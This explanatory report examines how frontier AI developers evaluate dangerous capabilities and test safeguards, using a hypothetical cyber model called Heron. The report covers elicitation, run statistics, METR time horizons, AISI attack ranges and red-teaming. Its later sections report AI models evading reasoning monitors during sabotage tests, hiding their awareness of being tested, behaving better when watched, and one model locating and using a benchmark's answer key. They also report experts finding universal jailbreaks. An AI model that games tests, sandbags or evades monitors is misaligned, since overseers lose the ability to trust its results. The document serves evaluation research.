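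Changing only the compute budget can change an evaluation's result. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted it. AISI keeps the limit and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. That is a sensible way to measure a trend, but a developer would be wrong to use the same set-up to show that its model lacks an ability.

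Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and sets two minimum requirements. The developer must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in its scenario. It must also match how it expects customers to use the model, including integrations it plans and those it knows of for similar models, unless it can rule out such use of its own model. For Heron, the first requirement means considering what a ransom group with modest skills could do, such as downloading someone else's scaffold and letting Heron retry for days. The second means connecting Heron to the code scanners its vetted customers will use.

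The first part is hard to enforce because Samwald and colleagues give no figures for the misuse actor's skill or resources. They do give figures for the outsiders a developer must secure its model against, who are comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. For misuse, the developer writes the scenario, so it can lower the minimum testing required by assuming less skilled attackers. The general requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques limits how far it can lower that minimum, but a similar benchmark attacker for each specified risk would make the minimum much easier to check.

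Developers vary widely in how much they publish about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports on their 2025 models with this part of the Code. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in its chemical and biological tests. OpenAI also reported using such versions but didn't specify in which evaluations, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per problem in its cyber tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These developers may have done some without reporting it, but without a description outsiders can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability.

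### Validity and the number of runs

Full assessments must also meet three standards of rigour, which the Code's glossary defines:

- *Internal validity* means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible" within the test setting and free from methodological flaws. Large samples, repeated runs and keeping test answers out of the training data all help to show it.
- *External validity* means that the tester has calibrated the evaluation well enough for its results to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. The developer might document how the test environment differs from the real one.
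- *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Independent replication is one way to show it, and giving the AI Office the materials securely is another.

Internal validity fails most easily when an evaluation uses too few runs. Suppose that Heron breaks into a particular practice server in 30% of runs. An evaluator who stopped after five runs would have a 0.7^5 = 0.168, or about 17%, chance of seeing no success, and might then conclude that Heron lacks the ability. With nine runs, the chance of missing it falls to 4%. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

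Rarer successes are even easier to miss. If Heron succeeds in only 5% of runs, an evaluation of ten runs will record no successes 60% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that runs are independent and that the attacker can fail without being caught. Where the second assumption holds, the developer should report both the average success rate and the chance of at least one success over a realistic number of attempts.

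### METR's time horizon

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because tasks differ in difficulty. METR addresses this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates this horizon.

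METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then runs the model six times on each task, checks for runs that cheated the scoring, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. METR (2026) gives the formula, which can be rearranged as

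p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 50%, whatever β is. Suppose that Heron's results give h = 4 hours and β = 1. The curve then predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

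The time horizon measures task length by how long a person takes, not by how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help an attacker on some tasks but not on others.

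For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 80% horizon was only about an hour, so the result depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The 50% estimate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. METR later found that about 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true length, so the errors can be large.

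The time horizon also depends on the slope of the fitted curve. When METR replaced every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because better results on short tasks made the curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes this mainly to a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

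The time a task takes humans is also an uneven scale of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

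Keeping most tasks private helps keep them out of training data, which protects internal validity, but it also makes the results harder to reproduce. METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, so anyone can refit the curve, but few outsiders could repeat the runs.

The sharpest disagreement is about external validity. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most real work depends on context, other people and unclear goals. METR acknowledges this and has found that models do much worse when graders judge their work as a whole. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the measure is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace workers or pose severe risks, partly because the human sample is small and biased. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI show far shorter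 time horizons on real research work.

METR has since broadened its tests. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

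Witkin's conclusion is too strong for risk assessment. Finding and exploiting a software flaw is often a well-defined task with a clear test of success, much closer to the tasks in METR's suite than ordinary office work is. A rising horizon is a good reason to run more specific tests, and could well serve as a trigger point. But the horizon averages over many kinds of software task and becomes unreliable above 16 hours on the suite METR used until autumn, so it can't establish whether a model can carry out a particular attack.

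### AISI's simulated network attack

AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. It counts completed steps as well as completed attacks, so it can detect progress before any model completes the full attack.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

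One success in ten attempts is enough to show that a model can do something, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The increase from three successes to six is also inconclusive on its own. If both checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour would occur by chance nearly one time in five. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, provides stronger evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before.

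Cooling Tower also shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range and never reached the industrial systems, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking them.

AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had directed it to and given it access. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so it made no claim about well-defended networks. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even results at that budget may understate what the model can do.

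If Heron achieved the same result, its developer would have to revise both the 20% and the earlier estimate's assumption that one working exploit in ten leads to a hospital shutdown. The one-in-ten figure comes from past incidents in which people had to do the rest of the attack themselves. A model that can move through a network unaided would probably raise that share, at least for poorly defended hospitals. The size of the increase depends on how many hospitals resemble the range, which no test of the model can establish.

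### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners do biology in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless stand-ins and gave no technical guidance. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

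The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. For growing cells alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

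This trial can't rule out that AI helped. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It does give fairly good evidence against a very large average effect for beginners using mid-2025 models. That is useful because the same generation of models beat experts on some question sets, which might have suggested such an effect.

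How far the finding extends depends on the misuse actor. For a beginner working alone, the participants' prompting is close to the minimum the Code requires. Many of them used the models poorly: 40% never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist would recognise more of the models' errors and ask better questions, so the trial is a poor guide to the risk from skilled groups. The researchers caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

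The width of the interval would matter greatly in a release decision. Suppose a similar trial of Heron with would-be hackers produced the same estimate and interval. The central estimate of 1.42 would raise the chance of a working exploit from 5% without the model to 7.1% with it, adding €2.1 million a year in expected harm. At the top of the interval, the chance would be 13.1% and the added harm €8.1 million a year. At the bottom, Heron would reduce expected harm by €1.3 million a year. A developer that reported only "no significant difference" would be hiding most of that range.

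Such a trial is also slow. The laboratory work alone took twice the 20 business days the Code suggests, and the results appeared six months after that work ended. A developer that wants this evidence before release has to run the trial on an early checkpoint or rely on results for an older model. Either way, it must then use faster, less realistic tests to argue that the finished model would give no more help than the model tested in the trial.

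## Red-teaming and tests of safeguards

Capability evaluations test Heron with its refusals switched off. Customers get a different version, with a filter on exploit requests and a vetting procedure for new accounts, and the decision to release it relies on both controls working. Developers check whether they work by *red-teaming*, which is open-ended adversarial testing for failures, misuse routes and weak safeguards. The testers choose each attempt based on the result of the last one.

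### Two jobs with one name

One job of red-teaming is to find behaviour that nobody expected. Measure 3.2 of the Code requires open-ended testing for such behaviour and lists red-teaming as one possible method. For example, a red-teamer might ask Heron to repair a backup script and notice that it has copied the administrator's password into its own notes. No existing test would have scored that, because nobody had thought of it. After the red-teamer finds it, the developer can write a fixed test to measure how often it happens. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has described red-teaming in much this way, as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluations.

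Red-teamers also measure how well safeguards hold under attack. They know which forbidden output they want and try to get it from the model with its safeguards on. They usually look for a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. A *universal* jailbreak works across a range of such requests.

A developer that announces "extensive red-teaming" may have done either job, or neither very well. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and that some researchers worry the exercise can be more performance than risk reduction. Several neighbouring activities add to the confusion:

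| Activity | What it examines | Who chooses the attempts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The model and its safeguards | Recruited testers, who adapt as they go | Descriptions of failures and the effort each one took |
| Fixed evaluation | A skill or tendency named beforehand | The evaluator, before the test starts | A score that others can compare across models |
| Bug bounty | Usually a released product | Anyone who wants the reward | Reports of single flaws, with no record of failed attempts |
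| Penetration test | The developer's networks, accounts and buildings | Security specialists | Routes by which a thief could reach the model's parameters |

The Code also uses "red-teaming" for tests of the developer's own security. In Appendix 4.5, Samwald and colleagues call for frequent red-teaming of network and physical access to find gaps. A company could do a great deal of this without having testers try to misuse the model.

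### An exercise from scoping to report

Heron's developer starts from its ransom scenario, in which a group with modest skills attacks a hospital. Before testing begins, the developer defines a breach in writing as an output from the customer version that would bring such a group materially closer to a working exploit. If it waited for the results, it could choose a definition that excluded an awkward finding.

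It then recruits eight people. Three write exploits professionally, two have run hospital networks, and three specialise in bypassing model safeguards. The Code asks for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and suggests a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field as evidence.

The team gets two versions of Heron. It first uses the helpful-only version to learn which steps of the attack Heron can perform, to avoid spending a week extracting an exploit that doesn't work. It then attacks the customer version with the filter, account checks and monitoring all switched on. This must be the same version that the developer will ship.

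If a team of eight works seven hours a day and spends half of the Code's suggested 20 business days on attacks and the rest on preparation and analysis, it spends 560 person-hours attacking. The team logs its hours and both its failed and successful attempts.

Two specialists other than the person who found the breach then grade it. They check whether it can be repeated, how many kinds of forbidden request it works on, and how much time and expertise it took. They also compare Heron's answer with the helpful-only version's answer to the same request, because a jailbroken model may comply and still get things wrong. Many real exercises leave out this comparison. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), they tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely establish what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

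Suppose the team finds a universal jailbreak and the developer changes the filter. The first retest repeats the attack to check that it now fails. This *regression test* shows only that the developer has blocked that attack. For the second retest, a tester who knows nothing about the fix looks for a new jailbreak. The results go into the Model Report, which must also describe the limitations of each safeguard.

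### Comparing the model with and without safeguards

Measure 7.3 of the Code requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. In the earlier estimate, Heron added €15 million a year in expected harm without controls and €1.5 million with them. A much weaker model might add €1.5 million without any controls. Although the versions customers get would look equally safe, Heron's expected harm would rise tenfold if criminals got round its controls, while the weaker model's would not change.

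Suppose there is a 20% chance that criminals get past both of Heron's controls for a whole year. The expected harm is then

0.8 × €1.5 million + 0.2 × €15 million = €4.2 million,

nearly three times the figure the developer would have reported on the assumption that the controls hold. For the weaker model, the same 20% changes nothing.

For the same reason, Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test safeguards more broadly and deeply when the decision depends more on them. The developer must consider whether each safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. A brief check would do for the weaker model, but Heron's controls are supposed to remove nine-tenths of the expected harm, so testing them takes determined attackers and repeated rounds. The Code does not specify how many hours or testers "appropriate" depth requires,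 but the comparison in Measure 7.3 at least gives the AI Office a basis for objecting when a developer relies heavily on a safeguard it has barely tested.

Company policies have been uneven on this point. Anthropic's policy, since replaced, required red-teaming, rapid fixes and monitoring for its more dangerous models, but the Future of Life Institute's comparison of frameworks in force in autumn 2025 found that it stated these as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols. OpenAI's framework required a report on the measured effectiveness of each safeguard and the remaining risk, which is closer to what the Code asks for.

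OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its latest release, GPT-6 Astra, can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing the model broadly therefore depends unusually heavily on its safeguards.

The comparison is much less useful for a model whose parameters anyone can download. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains that users can cheaply strip out trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and that the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts. Unless new evidence shows otherwise, the developer of such a model should base its decision on the figure measured without safeguards.

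### What recent exercises found

By December 2025, AISI had tested the safeguards of many leading systems by posing as an attacker, and had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The effort needed to get past safeguards varied widely between models. On one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness, and the attack worked on 98% of requests for help with biological misuse. On another, released six months later, experts spent more than seven hours developing a new attack, which worked on 89% of such requests. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. These figures come from only two models, and protection also varied within a single model. One took five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes for other kinds.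 A developer therefore can't use a good result in biology as evidence that a model is protected against cyber misuse.

More capable models were not much better at resisting attacks. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a standard capability score explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

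In a 2026 test of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The test therefore provides good evidence that the earlier safeguards were weak, but almost none about how well the safeguards that reached customers work.

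OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it offers less protection against an attacker who can retry. If ten attempts were independent and each had the average chance of success, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10), and past Sol's more than 99% of the time. Refusals are only the first layer of safeguards, and repeated failed attempts may trigger the monitoring behind them. OpenAI also repeated the jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks.

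Another set of tests covered the monitors that OpenAI now relies on to read its models' written reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage tasks without the monitors noticing, and the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade detection, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions overall. Still, a safeguard against loss of control has to work against a model that is trying to defeat it, so telling the model to evade detection is the right way to test the monitors.

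### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers make 300 attempts on Heron's filter and none gets through. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Under the statistical *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is roughly 3/n after n attempts without a breach. After 300 such attempts, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but a rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 breaches in a million attempts. Lowering the bound to one breach in a million attempts would require about three million attempts without a breach.

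*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to clean results on a test with 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark. If an evaluator thinks Heron is equally likely to have a filter that lets through 1% of attacks or one that lets through 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability of the worse filter from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers that probability only to 44%. Tests of this size are therefore useful for common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones, which matter most for a catastrophic risk.

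All of this assumes that attempts are independent, and in red-teaming they often aren't, for two reasons. First, testers write variations on a few ideas, and if one variation fails, others on the same idea probably will too. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per idea and ρ is the correlation between them. If Heron's 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas with ten variations each, and ρ is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 300/1.9 ≈ 158 independent attempts, and the upper bound nearly doubles to roughly 1.9%.

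The second is that testers adapt. Kaur counts 60 attempts by someone who learns from each one as a single trial. If five people made the 300 attempts in this way, the developer has five campaigns without a success, and the upper bound on the success rate of similar campaigns is 45%, the same as for five failed runs in a capability evaluation. This bound is more relevant to a filter that will face determined people than the 1% bound, which applies to single attempts.

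Real attackers also adapt and copy one another, so the million attempts after release will not be random draws from the testers' list. There may be no breach for months, and then most attempts may succeed once somebody finds and posts a universal jailbreak. The 10,000 figure therefore illustrates how little 300 attempts can rule out and is not a forecast.

A clean campaign can still be strong evidence if the team is good at telling weak safeguards from sound ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak filters and 10% of sound ones. If Heron's filter is equally likely to be either, one clean campaign lowers the chance that it is weak from 50% to 10%. If the team instead breaks 85% of sound filters, the chance falls only to 40%. The developer can estimate how often the team breaks weak filters by giving it a filter with a known weakness and seeing how often it succeeds. Kaur notes that laboratories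 routinely build reference models for this kind of check but almost never publish the rate. It is harder to estimate how often the team breaks sound filters, because nobody can be sure that a filter is sound.

### Can red-teaming show more than that flaws exist?

Sceptics argue that red-teaming can't show whether a risk is acceptable, because a breach proves only that a flaw exists and a clean result proves little. One review, cited in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, drew on a public red-teaming event in 2023 and concluded that the practice "cannot effectively assess and mitigate" the harms of AI in real social settings. AISI's record strengthens the objection, because if experts break every system they test, another break hardly distinguishes a good safeguard from a bad one.

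Measuring the effort needed to defeat a safeguard partly shows how well it works. AISI broke the safeguards of both models it tested, but a safeguard that takes experts seven hours to defeat stops many people who could get past one that takes ten minutes. Raw counts of vulnerabilities are less helpful because they grow with the number of people taking part. AISI and the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 in one exercise on AI agents. Success rates are also hard to compare across exercises because they depend on the testers, the prompts and the scoring rule as well as the model.

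Effort is a limited measure because once a jailbreak circulates, other attackers can use it without repeating the seven hours of work. Developers therefore also need repeated rounds of testing. If Heron's testers took nine hours to find the first universal jailbreak and 30 to find another after the first was fixed, easy jailbreaks may be running out. If the second also took nine hours, the fix did little more than block the first one. Each round needs some new testers, because a team that has run out of ideas would also take longer to find the next jailbreak.

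Monitoring after release catches some of what testing misses. The Code's examples include bug bounties, reporting channels for users, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. AISI argues that strong safeguards can delay misuse long enough for others to prepare, though it does not expect them to prevent all of it.

Red-teaming and monitoring can replace the invented 20% in Heron's estimate with a better-founded figure. Suppose repeated rounds of red-teaming suggest that outsiders will get past both controls about six times a year. If the developer notices and closes each gap within a week, Heron is exposed for six weeks in 52, and the expected harm is about €3.1 million a year. If it takes four weeks each time, the figure is €7.7 million. This assumes that criminals use each gap at once and that the harm is proportional to the time it stays open, but after release the developer can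 check how often new breaches appear and how long each one lasts against the numbers used in the estimate.

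## Why a test result may understate or misstate risk

Suppose Heron never gets past the first few machines of a practice hospital network, and its developer concludes that the model can't take over a real one. Like a clean red-teaming result, a failed capability test is good evidence only if the test would probably have revealed the problem. To get from "Heron did not show the ability" to "Heron lacks it", the developer relies on five premises:

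1. The tests cover the routes by which someone could cause the harm, at the difficulty that matters.
2. The tester's elicitation was at least as good as a misuse actor's will be.
3. The model tried.
4. The test resembles the real setting.
5. Nothing relevant changes after the test.

If the five premises were independent and the developer were 90% sure of each, it could be only 59% sure that all of them hold (0.9^5). If one fails, Heron might still lack the ability, but the test would give much less reason to think so. The inference also assumes that the score is accurate, which depends on sound test items and on how the tester treats cheating.

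### Gaps in coverage and tests that are too easy

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well popular public benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They had a language model label each of the 194,955 questions in six benchmarks with every listed capability and propensity that the question tests. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model's labels agreed well with the experts' (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

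| Specified risk | Share of questions counted as relevant | Questions on the most direct capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN knowledge and reasoning |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

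The figure for manipulation is much less reassuring than it looks, because only about 0.3% of the questions test manipulation directly. Almost all the questions it counts are about hallucination or bias, and a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question counted as a hallucination. The researchers also added up the totals for each label, so a question with two labels counts twice.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. Prandi and colleagues picked general benchmarks that developers often cite, added one newer set of expert questions, and left out coding tests and the specialised, often confidential tests that outside evaluators run. Their study shows that a good score on the popular benchmarks is almost no evidence about three of the four specified risks, but because it left out those tests, it can't show that developers neglect cyber risk. Public coverage has since improved.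 Emmerson and colleagues found benchmarks for all four risks, though they warn that coverage is still uneven. Vanschoren considered cybersecurity testing quite mature in 2025 and tests of manipulation still at an early stage.

Even a full set of tests can miss a route to harm. If Heron's developer tests only whether the model can write exploits, it will overlook the risk that a gang uses Heron to trick an administrator into revealing a password. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

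A test can also be too easy. If a model passes nearly every task, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart on 8 May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the estimate for a very capable model depended heavily on the fitted curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A developer whose Framework set a limit at 40 hours could not use this suite to show that a model was below that limit.

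### Under-elicitation

Testers usually have far less time than the people who might misuse a model. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, including choosing a scaffold and checking about 1,000 runs. Once Heron is on the market, a criminal group can spend months on it and copy methods that other users have published. Testers outside the company also depend on what the developer gives them. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version, access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software. A tester without these would probably have elicited less capability from the model.

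Nobody can rule out that someone will find a better prompt next month, so a negative result is most useful when the tester reports how the score changes with more effort. Suppose a model completes 10 steps of a simulated attack with 10 million tokens, 11 with 50 million and still 11 with 100 million. More compute is then unlikely to help much. If it completes 10, 16 and 22 steps with the same budgets, the tester stopped too early. AISI was in roughly this position when the best models it tested were still improving at 100 million tokens.

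A model's score may level off as testers increase one kind of effort, but a new scaffold or a round of fine-tuning could still raise it. The developer can allow for that only with a safety margin.

### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

A model may fail a test because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To do that, it would normally need *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognises it is being tested. But a model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can, so evidence of awareness isn't by itself evidence of sandbagging.

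Models are good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts from evaluations and real use and asked 12 models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest version did best within each of the three closed-model families. The choice of questions could under-elicit this ability. A fixed set that another team had selected for a single model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model.

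A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so many developers search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model may become more aware of being tested while mentioning it less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test settings and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that looked only at unprompted remarks would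 have concluded that the newer model was less aware. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable, which makes the absence of such remarks even weaker evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

Researchers have looked in models' internal activity for signs of awareness of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and in under 1% of real conversations. But these methods are hard to validate because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test.

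To get around this problem, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning, so the sign marked each answer in which the model had presumably recognised a test without saying so. Three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, including ten linear probes (simple classifiers), could not reliably predict when the sign would appear.

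That result is discouraging because the trained model relied on conspicuous cues. It added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on a multiple-choice exam but to only 5% of its answers on a set of harmful requests. However, the researchers had fitted the methods to the original Qwen model, and the extra training may have changed the model's internal activity enough to put the methods at a disadvantage.

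The evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed:

- OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning, as Vishwarupe and colleagues recount.
- Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing awareness, and in some cases this made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios that tempted it to, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).
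- Another group inserted or removed such remarks in the reasoning of open models and saw at most small effects on their answers, as Donnelly and colleagues note.
- In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others.

The robot result is only a correlation, and an obviously dangerous task may be both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse. In one episode the model suspected a test, considered refusing, guessed that the testers wanted it to carry on, and did so. The experiments that directly changed models' awareness of being tested are stronger evidence. They indicate that tests can make some frontier models look better behaved than they are, and that the size of this effect varies too much between models for a standard correction.

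Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use, and give an example of how it can affect a safety claim. Suppose Heron breaks into neighbouring machines in 5% of tests, and its developer's limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests a differential of −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use would be 5 − (−20) = 25%, well over the limit. More runs of the same test would only measure the 5% more precisely. Pooling tests with real use would not reveal the problem either, because a model that behaves well in every test and badly in all real use can have the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. But the finding that Heron *can* break into a machine holds whatever the differential is, because one genuine success establishes it.

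Most of this research concerns models that behave better when they recognise a test. None of the results above shows a frontier model deliberately failing a test of dangerous capability. In one prominent case, recognising the test raised the model's score. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that its questions came from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key.

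It would be unwise to assume that models always try their best on tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise the test. In capability tests, a developer can partly check for deliberate underperformance by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps by more than so little training could plausibly explain. The developer can also check whether the model does worse than an earlier, weaker checkpoint.

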